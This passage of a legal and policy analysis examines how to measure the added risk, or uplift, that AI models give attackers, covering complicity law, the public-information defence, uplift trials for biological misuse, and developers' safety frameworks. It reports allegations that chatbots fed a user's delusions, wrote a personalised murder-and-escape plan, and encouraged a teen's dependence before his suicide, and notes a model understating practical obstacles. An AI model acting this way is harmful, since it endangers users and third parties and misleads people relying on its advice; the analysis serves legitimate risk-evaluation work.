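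Luttig's central argument in *Rice* and the Supreme Court's two decisions do not depend on whether the criminals could have got the same help elsewhere. *Taamneh* comes closest to that question, because the Supreme Court criticised the appeals court for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS instead of how culpable the companies were. Uplift roughly measures a tool's value to an attacker, so high uplift alone would not make a developer an accomplice. On Luttig's reasoning, a developer that intended to help could not easily excuse itself by showing that the uplift was low.

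Like the social media companies, a chatbot developer offers the same service to everybody. But the platforms carried what ISIS wrote, while a model writes an answer to the attacker's question, which is closer to what Paladin provided. The developer's state of mind is still very different from Paladin's, because the developer normally doesn't know about the conversation and usually trains the model to refuse. If its staff had flagged a user's plans and kept serving him, the developer would know of a particular wrongdoer, as the pharmacy did, although the pharmacy had also pushed the doctor to buy more.

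These decisions limit negligence claims less than they might seem to. Mexico mostly alleged a lack of reasonable care, and it had to prove aiding and abetting only because a federal statute shields gun companies from most lawsuits over criminal misuse. That statute does not protect AI developers. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is also closer to negligence than to complicity, because it refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" and doesn't require intent to help. The definition lists help with making weapons, so excluding a scenario because a human commits the final crime would make little sense.

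### The defence that it was already public

SB 53 lets a developer exclude risks posed by information that is public elsewhere in a similar form. Earlier American rules on dangerous information have differed on whether publication should allow such an exclusion.

After the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, Congress ordered a study of how easily people could find bomb-making instructions. The US Department of Justice presented its findings in the *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997). According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the department found that terrorist "cookbooks" were readily available on the internet and elsewhere, that criminals had used them and would continue to, and that existing federal law had gaps. Congress then made it a crime to teach or distribute information about making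 explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that it be used in a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the recipient intends to use it that way.

The offence has no exception for published information. A man who photocopies a library's bomb manual for someone he knows is planning an attack commits the offence, even if the attacker could have gone to the library himself. As in *Rice*, liability depends on the supplier's intent or knowledge. A developer assessing a model before release has no such intent or knowledge about any particular user, so the offence is of little help in deciding how to count the risk.

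*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is more relevant to models because it concerned someone who had pieced information together. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had explained how a hydrogen bomb works in an article for the magazine *The Progressive*. He said he had relied on public documents, interviews and tours of weapons facilities. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act. It argued that some of the information in the article was not public, and that even public facts could endanger national security once someone had combined them.

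Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes enormous resources, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and so develop one faster. In effect, he found uplift over a baseline in which a government's scientists have the scattered sources and must work out the connections themselves.

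The magazine appealed, but before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. The letter ended the case because an injunction can't keep published information secret. But the letter is no reason to stop attributing harm to the article, which an attacker may still have used.

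*Progressive* is weak authority for the view that assembling public facts can be dangerous in itself. Warren issued only a preliminary order, no higher court reviewed it, and he believed some of the content had never been public. A stronger, practical argument for the view is that a plan can help an attacker more than the papers it draws on.

US export controls take nearly the opposite approach. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which restrict sending certain technology abroad, do not generally apply to technology or software that is "published". It counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, an open conference or a website. The exclusion applies even if the source is obscure and a clear copy would save the recipient a lot of time.

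One exception is for files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled milling machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame. Regulators still control these files even if someone has posted them online. This makes sense if ease of use matters as well as secrecy, because the machine replaces most of the skill needed to make a gun from a drawing.

In January 2025 the department extended the idea of publication to AI models. Its rule on exporting the weights of advanced models exempted published weights and the weights of closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. In May 2025 the department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

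These approaches give different results for a model that helps a user with thirty published papers:

| What the model adds | Export-control approach | Government's argument in *Progressive* | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies one paper's method | Excluded | No added danger from assembly | Excluded |
| Combines the papers into a plan, with no new facts | Probably excluded | May be dangerous | Probably counts |
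| Explains the plan and corrects the user's mistakes | Excluded only if the advice is itself published | May be dangerous, though a magazine article can't do this | Probably counts |

The export-control approach is easier to apply, because an exporter can check whether a fact is in print. It is also the least suitable for measuring what a model adds, because it leaves out the work of finding, selecting and explaining facts. SB 53's phrase "in a substantially similar form" allows that work to be counted, but requires a harder judgement about what is similar.

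### Lawsuits over violence and self-harm by users

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued an early ruling on causation in an AI case in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app where people talk with fictional characters played by a language model. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to it and came to believe the characters were real. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google.

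The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. In May 2025 Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the others continue. She made three rulings that bear on responsibility for what a user does:

- *Duty.* Under Florida law, a defendant is not liable for another person's suicide without a legal duty, and Garcia conceded that the companies never had physical custody of her son. Conway found a duty on another ground: by releasing the app, the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. A general risk was enough.
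- *Failure to warn.* Garcia had to allege that the missing warning was a proximate cause of the death. She had stated that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway held this sufficient. Garcia did not also have to allege that she usually read and followed warnings.
- *Google's part.* Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. Conway distinguished *Taamneh* because Twitter served the general public, whereas Google had allegedly fitted its services to Character Technologies' needs. Together with allegations that Google knew of the dangers from its own research, this could support a claim for aiding and abetting.

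Conway did not analyse whether the boy's own act broke the causal connection, or whether he might have turned to a different chatbot. The failure-to-warn claim compared a mother who had been warned with one who hadn't, with everything else unchanged. Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech. She allowed the product liability claims only so far as they arose from the app's design, such as its failure to check ages, and not from ideas in the conversations. That distinction could be a serious obstacle for a claimant whose only complaint is that a model gave an attacker information.

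FIRE, a free-speech organisation, called Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory and noted that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that such early victories may give claimants false hope. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard evidence on what caused the death.

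Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits in September over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. The claimants allege that OpenAI could have prevented the attack, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). The province has also sued, alleging that staff had flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT as dangerous and that OpenAI's leaders rejected a recommendation to tell the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). If the province proves this, OpenAI could hardly argue that it had no reason to suspect this user. The dispute over causation would then be about whether the police would have stopped the shooting, and the existence of other chatbots would matter little.

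In a Florida case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a man plan the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI's argument relies on the more specific kind of foresight, which is knowledge of this gunman's plan. Conway's approach to duty would favour the widow, but one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind another.

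Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit closer to the problem of public information. It alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband, then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and escape punishment. OpenAI might show that every technique in the plan was already on the internet. If the allegation is true, though, the model also adapted those techniques to her household, which no website had done.

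## How trials measure what a model adds

Before releasing a model, a developer can test what it adds by running an *uplift trial*, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of the uplift for people of that skill on that task. In a lawsuit, the parties can instead argue from one user's conversations with the model, which a developer doesn't have before release.

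### The steps of a trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe a laboratory trial that was the largest of its kind when they published it in February 2026. They proceeded as follows:

1. They recruited people who resembled the attacker in the scenario. They wanted novices, so they accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. They found 153 around Boston, most of them undergraduates.
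2. An independent statistician assigned 77 of these people at random to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Because chance decided who got the models, the groups should have been alike in everything except their tools.
3. They set tasks that stood in for parts of the scenario, since nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon. The five tasks, which included growing cells and producing a harmless virus, represented skills that someone would need to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone for eight weeks without a teacher.
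4. They graded the results without knowing who had used a model. Two coordinators collected samples under code numbers and mixed the groups' samples together.
5. They compared the groups on an outcome they had registered in advance, which was the share of people who completed three core tasks.

The models in this trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help. It did not measure how often an attacker would get that help from a product with its filters on.

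Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the model does the task alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) show why in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 0.25 and models alone scored 0.49, so the novices would have done better by copying the models' answers. A trial without the third condition would not have shown this, and would have understated what the same models could do for a user who trusted them more.

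### Choosing a control group means choosing a baseline

The people without the model are the *control group*, and the rules they work under set the counterfactual baseline. Hong and colleagues let their control group use Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and online textbooks. They blocked email, messaging and known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, and let participants read forums but not post on them. A real attacker without AI could ask a stranger on a forum, so in this respect the baseline was too weak, which would tend to overstate the uplift.

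A strong baseline can also eliminate the uplift. In one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the published paper that the task was based on. The control group scored 0.58 and the group with models scored 0.53, which the researchers considered statistically similar. They suspect this was because participants with the paper no longer had to find the right source. The result is uncertain, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

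Keeping AI out of the control group is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that websites contain AI-written text. Participants can also use a commercial chatbot at home, whereas people in a drug trial usually can't buy the drug. In Hong and colleagues' control group, 4 of 76 people admitted occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which has no AI summaries, and logged all model use on their own platform. They could not rule out use elsewhere, but most participants on the written tasks were paid by the hour and had little reason to cheat.

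The effect of such leaks is easy to calculate. Suppose the true chance of success is 2% without a model and 5% with it, and a fifth of the control group secretly uses the model. The control group's success rate becomes:

(0.8 × 2%) + (0.2 × 5%) = 2.6%

The measured ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.9, and the measured difference from 3 percentage points to 2.4, even though the model is no less helpful.

Whether AI summaries in a search engine count as a leak depends on the baseline researchers want. To measure what the model adds to the tools people have today, they should let the control group search in the ordinary way, summaries included, though this baseline moves as the tools change. For a fixed baseline, they have to recreate an older internet. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it measures uplift against the tools of 2023. Its control group had the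 internet but no model. This is a reasonable approximation of the 2023 baseline, but web pages from 2026 may contain explanations that an AI wrote after 2023.

Researchers can also give the control group an older model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which METR, an evaluation organisation, randomly gave people either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same piece of machine-learning code run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. With this design, researchers don't have to stop the control group from using AI, but they can't measure how much either model adds beyond what a search engine provides.

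### What the main trials found

The table lists the main biological and chemical trials, and one on hacking. Ratios above 1 favour the group with the model.

| Trial | Participants | Control group's tools | Models | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Web | Unnamed | Viability of attack plans | Ratio 0.94, not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Web | GPT-4 | Quality of answers on making biological threats | Ratio 1.15, not significant |
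| Meta, 2024 | 62 employees | No model | Llama 3 | Completing a hacking challenge | Not significant |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Number not published | No model | Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Score for plans to acquire a bioweapon | Ratio 2.53 (significant) and 1.70 (not significant) |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Internet, AI blocked | Leading models of mid-2025 | Completing three laboratory tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without; not significant |
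| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Internet, AI forbidden | Several models of 2025 | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | About 5% without models, over 17% with them |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 12 biologists with the model, 6 without | Internet | Claude Mythos Preview | Quality of a written virology protocol | Significantly better than control |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 7 chemists with the model, 3 without | Internet | Claude Mythos 5 | Plans for a novel chemical agent | "Significant uplift", no figures |

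The RAND and OpenAI trials are now mainly of historical interest. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, gives a p-value of 0.64 for the RAND trial. If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

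Anthropic's 2025 trial was the first of these to show a clear effect. According to Zhang and colleagues, it contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 2.1 for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, taken from its system card. But when Anthropic tested that model again in the Opus 4 trial, on the same kind of task, its ratio was 1.5 and no longer significant. The change presumably came from differences in the participants, control group or grading, or from chance.

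These trials all graded written work, but Hong and colleagues tested whether people could do the work in a laboratory. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratio of the completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models greatly reducing the completion rate or more than doubling it.

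Their abstract also reports an increase of about 1.4 times, which comes from an analysis they added afterwards that pooled the results of all five tasks. It estimates that models multiply the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that they help at all. The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a gap just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

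Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with models of about the same age. The main difference is that their tasks took place on a computer and required only a correct answer. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Anthropic's 2026 trials with control groups were small. In the Mythos Preview trial, the company asked PhD biologists to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for a group with Opus 4.6. People with Mythos Preview also did better than those with only the internet, but they fell well short of the threshold Anthropic had set for a notable capability, which was fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

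In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest biological evidence came from an exercise with no control group. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The baseline is an expert's guess, which takes less work than running a control group but can be wrong in ways that no statistical test would reveal.

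Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) relies on similar judgements and reports no results from an internet-only group. Experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists rated the help as equivalent to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0. Each expert has to imagine the baseline when using this scale, and an expert can find more in a textbook than a novice can. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to run larger evaluations with human participants and to have outsiders assess the risk.

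In cybersecurity, Meta's trial is the main controlled comparison. The same 62 volunteers worked with and without the model, so differences between people don't affect the comparison, but the volunteers might have improved with practice. Such trials also don't measure attacks that a model carries out by itself. Anthropic's September card tests that ability by giving hacking tasks directly to the model.

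### When one result looks both large and small

The Mythos Preview trial shows how much depends on what the researchers count. The figures below all come from the same protocols.

| What to count | With Opus 4.6 | With Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average critical failures out of 18 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 35% fewer |
| Average critical points passed out of 18 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 1.2 times as many |
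| Protocols without a critical failure | 0 | 0 | No difference |

The first two rows measure progress, and the model looks better in the first. The last row shows whether anyone could follow these protocols successfully. No one could, because a single critical failure ruins the procedure. But the last row doesn't show how close the protocols are to working, and a model that removed four more failures might change that result from none to many.

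An invented example shows how a rise in scores turns into successes. Suppose that people without a model score 50 out of 100 on average and people with it score 60. In both groups, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. The average has risen by a fifth. How many more people succeed depends on the score that success requires:

| Score needed to succeed | Succeed without the model | Succeed with it | Ratio | Difference |
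|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 75% | 1.5 | 25 points |
| 80 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 4.0 | 7 points |

If the task is hard, the model quadruples the number of successes but raises the success rate by only 7 percentage points. If the task is easier, it raises the rate by 25 points but multiplies the number of successes by only 1.5. A developer that wanted its model to look safe could report the percentage-point difference for hard tasks and the ratio of successes for easy ones.

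Some researchers report a third measure, the *odds ratio*. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", but the interval they give, from 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Their adjusted accuracies, about 5% and just over 17%, differ by a factor of about 3.5. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare but not when it is common, so anyone comparing trials has to check which measure each one reports. In Hong and colleagues' cell-growing task, the model group's success rate was 1.25 times the control group's, while the odds ratio was about 1.8.

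### From a task score to the chance of an attack

A scenario usually requires an attacker to complete several steps. His chance of success is the product of his chances at each one:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here each p is the chance that he completes the step, given that he completed the earlier ones. With four steps, the attacker who has a 2% chance without model A and a 5% chance with it might look like this:

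| Step | Chance without A | Chance with A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 2% | 5% |

A trial of step 3 would find a ratio of 2.5 and a difference of 30 points. The ratio is the same for the whole scenario, but the difference shrinks to 3 points. Assessors must make several assumptions to use such a trial, and most are hard to check.

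They must make assumptions about untested steps. Hong and colleagues left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, and they tested tasks separately rather than as one project. If the attacker also needed to complete a fifth step, and had a 10% chance of doing so with or without A, then A would raise his overall chance from 0.2% to 0.5%. The ratio would still be 2.5, but the difference would be a tenth as large as before.

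They must also assume, perhaps wrongly, that people who pass a step with the model's help will do as well at the next step as people who pass it unaided. Of every 100 people who reach step 3 with A, 50 complete it, but 30 of those 50 would have failed without A. If those 30 have only a 20% chance of completing step 4, while the other 20 still have a 50% chance, the overall chance of success with A is 3.2%, not 5%.

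Small effects might also multiply, so a "modest" effect on one task does not prove a modest effect on a long scenario. If A raised the chance at each of the four steps by a factor of 1.42, which is Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical task, the overall chance would rise from 2% to about 8%, a ratio of 4. Their data give little support for this, because their estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, possibly because the same capable people tend to succeed at every task, with or without a model.

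The participants may also differ from attackers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most such studies will use college students, who are likely to be motivated and already somewhat familiar with AI. An attacker may be less able than a student but may also have years to try. Anthropic warned that even a perfect written protocol would leave a significant gap between protocol and execution.

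Finally, performance on a safe task has to predict performance on the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing tasks by features such as complexity, required expertise and materials, and calculating how similar two tasks are. Researchers would then check whether results on one safe task predict results on similar safe tasks before applying them to a dangerous one. They suggest, for example, requiring the prediction to explain more than 25% of the variation in results. That could still leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can test whether the predictions hold for a real weapon.

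### How large a trial must be

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should reverse a habit of behavioural science, where researchers worry most about false alarms. Missing a dangerous model is worse than wrongly suspecting a safe one. They therefore recommend that researchers:

- decide on the smallest effect that would matter, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it;
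- report results both with and without corrections for testing many outcomes at once, since a strict correction like the one OpenAI used in 2024 can hide a real effect;
- treat a lack of significance as evidence of safety only if a further test shows that the effect lies within limits set in advance;
- register the plan beforehand, in a secure archive run by a government AI safety institute if the details are dangerous;
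- publish the scores for people alone, the model alone and both together, with their uncertainty.

Few trials meet this standard. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group completed them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that matters, which seems too high. In the earlier example, the attacker's chance rose from 2% to 5%, a ratio of only 2.5, yet that meant 300 more deaths a year. The top of the confidence interval in Hong and colleagues' trial is 2.62, so the trial would be reassuring by a standard of 5 but would show very little by a standard of 2.

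A lower standard requires far more people, however. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a trial needs about 230 people in each group for a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 10%. To detect a rise from 2% to 5%, it needs about 970 in each group. That is 1,940 people in total, more than twelve times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and nobody is likely to put that many novices through eight weeks of laboratory work. Trials will therefore have to rely on easier tasks or partial progress, which give more successes to count but are weaker evidence of whether anyone could finish.

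### Whether old null results apply to current models

The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial worked from June to August 2025. Developers had released better models by the time the results appeared in February 2026, and they have released several more since. The researchers cautioned against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

There is now evidence that the models' mistakes held the novices back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis with RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Accuracy matters most for assembling DNA, where Hong and colleagues also noticed that models recommended the wrong materials. People with models requested materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to request the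 right ones.

The usual reply is that novices lack *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily get from text. If this were the main barrier, better advice would change little. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity experts rely on this explanation too much, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the control group managed to grow cells with the internet alone, a task that was supposed to be difficult without a mentor.

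But more accurate advice doesn't guarantee more successes. People in the trial who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Anthropic's experts also found that Mythos 5.1 still presented guesses as figures and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and novices are less likely to challenge it. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would test this directly.

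Since such trials take months, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmarks, which are standard tests that a model takes by itself. They would fit a formula to past trials:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

U is the uplift ratio, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight that the researchers estimate from past trials. A developer could put a new model's scores into the formula and run a human trial only if the predicted uplift was high. But very few trials exist to estimate the weights from, and they used different tasks, participants and control groups. Also, the models in Hong and colleagues' trial had done very well on biology benchmarks, but the novices who used them did little better in the laboratory.

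How long a result stays valid also depends on whether it was positive or null. A positive result against a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, remains useful because a more capable successor with the same safeguards will probably help people at least as much. Anthropic relies on similar reasoning when it says that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. A null result doesn't carry over, because the next model may get right the step that the last one got wrong. Even a positive result can become outdated if the baseline moves, since the control group in the next trial may have a model as good as the one being tested.

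## Which baseline developers use in their own safety frameworks

Most large AI companies publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. A company may compare a model with other tools to decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and may consider its rivals when deciding how strongly to guard a model that has crossed one. OpenAI and Anthropic have used fixed baselines for the first decision while letting competitors affect the second.

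### Thresholds tied to a past year

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help to novices, meaning people with a basic technical background, who want to make a known threat. That help is measured against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. For the attacker in the earlier example, this is roughly the comparison with search engines and textbooks. Because the baseline is fixed, later releases can't shrink the 3 points that model A adds.

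Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, includes a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline includes GPT-4 but none of the stronger models that followed.

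The footnote begins with "e.g.", so Anthropic has not strictly bound itself to a 2023 baseline. The policy's threshold for known weapons specifies no baseline. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. In practice, Anthropic has measured uplift against the tools of 2023, according to its April 2026 system card.

The threshold for novel weapons used to have similar wording. In February 2026 it covered models that could significantly help threat actors make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic changed it on 26 May to "better track the threat model of concern", according to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026). The new threshold includes less damaging weapons, but the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. A model that halved the time an expert team needed might have met the old threshold,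 but it would not meet the new one unless it could also replace a specialist the team lacked.

The difference already matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic found its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon.

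A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research by fully replacing the company's researchers at a competitive cost. AI progress becoming twice as fast, plausibly because of automation, also crosses it. Progress must be double each of two baselines, the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest sustained rate it observed before AI contributed much.

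Suppose progress used to run at 10 units a year. The easy gains have since run out, so people working without AI would now manage only 4, but AI tools keep the rate at 10. The uplift from AI is then 2.5x, even though progress is no faster than before. Anthropic specified in its July revision that this case does not cross the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, because AI is only offsetting a slowdown. Comparing with past progress suits that purpose, but it would be a poor way to measure how much of today's progress depends on AI.

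### Thresholds that move with the market

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 had a stricter test. Meta would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe and the company could not mitigate the risk. This applies tort law's but-for test to a whole scenario, so a model doesn't uniquely enable a scenario that someone could still carry out with other tools.

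The "uniquely enable" test is stricter than a court's but-for test in one respect. A court could find that model A was probably a but-for cause of one attacker's success. But A arguably doesn't uniquely enable the scenario, even if no rival has released an equal model, because some attackers would succeed with search engines and textbooks alone.

Whether a model uniquely enables a scenario depends largely on how narrowly Meta describes that scenario. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, meaning those that existing tools could not bring about at the same scale, by the same kind of attacker or at the same cost. No model uniquely enables "someone makes a nerve agent", because governments have already done it, but a model might uniquely enable "a lone novice makes one for a few thousand dollars".

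Meta also had a lower tier, "high", for models that gave significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it. Meta would not release these models until it had reduced the risk. Neither tier's wording covered a model that enables a whole scenario but is not the only way to do so. Meta would presumably have put such a model in the high tier, because it is at least as dangerous as one that gives only partial help.

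Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the same month that both measure the help a model adds, without requiring the model to be the only source. Microsoft's risk assessment considers a model's uplift over currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks require "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. Neither framework ties its baseline to a date, so both baselines rise as new tools appear. Amazon doesn't specify whether publicly available tools include a rival's chatbot that the public can use but not download, though in the ordinary sense of the term they do.

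The table sorts these thresholds by baseline and shows whether the release of an equally capable model B would change the result for A.

| Framework | What the attacker has without the model | Does B's release change the result for A? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools of 2021 | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026, novel weapons | The best AI models of 2023, given as an example | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026, known weapons | Not stated | Unclear |
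| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools and resources | Yes |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Yes if B is open-weight, otherwise unclear |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Other publicly available research or tools | Probably, if the public can use B |

### Weaker safeguards when a rival has none

A company that sets a fixed threshold can still take competitors into account later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. But it allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because the added risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk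 from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a similar clause for when a rival develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards under four conditions:

1. It can rigorously confirm what the rival has done.
2. It judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
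3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The second condition tests marginal risk against a baseline that includes the rival's model. The fourth limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, whereas Anthropic's old exception had no such limit. But if the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would satisfy the fourth condition.

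Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework makes the company's commitments depend more broadly on other companies. The February 2025 version said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, because some protections have much less social value unless developers apply them widely. For security, the argument resembles the one for the European Code's exemption, since guarding Google's model prevents little harm if thieves can take an equally capable one from a careless rival. The clause had no conditions like OpenAI's second and fourth, so it gave the company more discretion.

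### Anthropic's collective-action argument

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy around the problem that competitors may not take the same precautions. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't.

Anthropic gives a collective-action argument for the change. Society cares about the total risk, which depends on several developers. If one developer pauses to build safeguards and the others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The one that paused also loses its ability to do safety research on advanced models and to benefit the public. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

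Anthropic describes its earlier policy as a commitment to reduce absolute risk regardless of what other developers did. This matches the opening of version 2.2 but leaves out the exception, which already allowed Anthropic to depart from its commitments because of competitors' behaviour. In the rewrite, Anthropic made fewer commitments for the same reason, so the policy changed less in principle than the company's description suggests.

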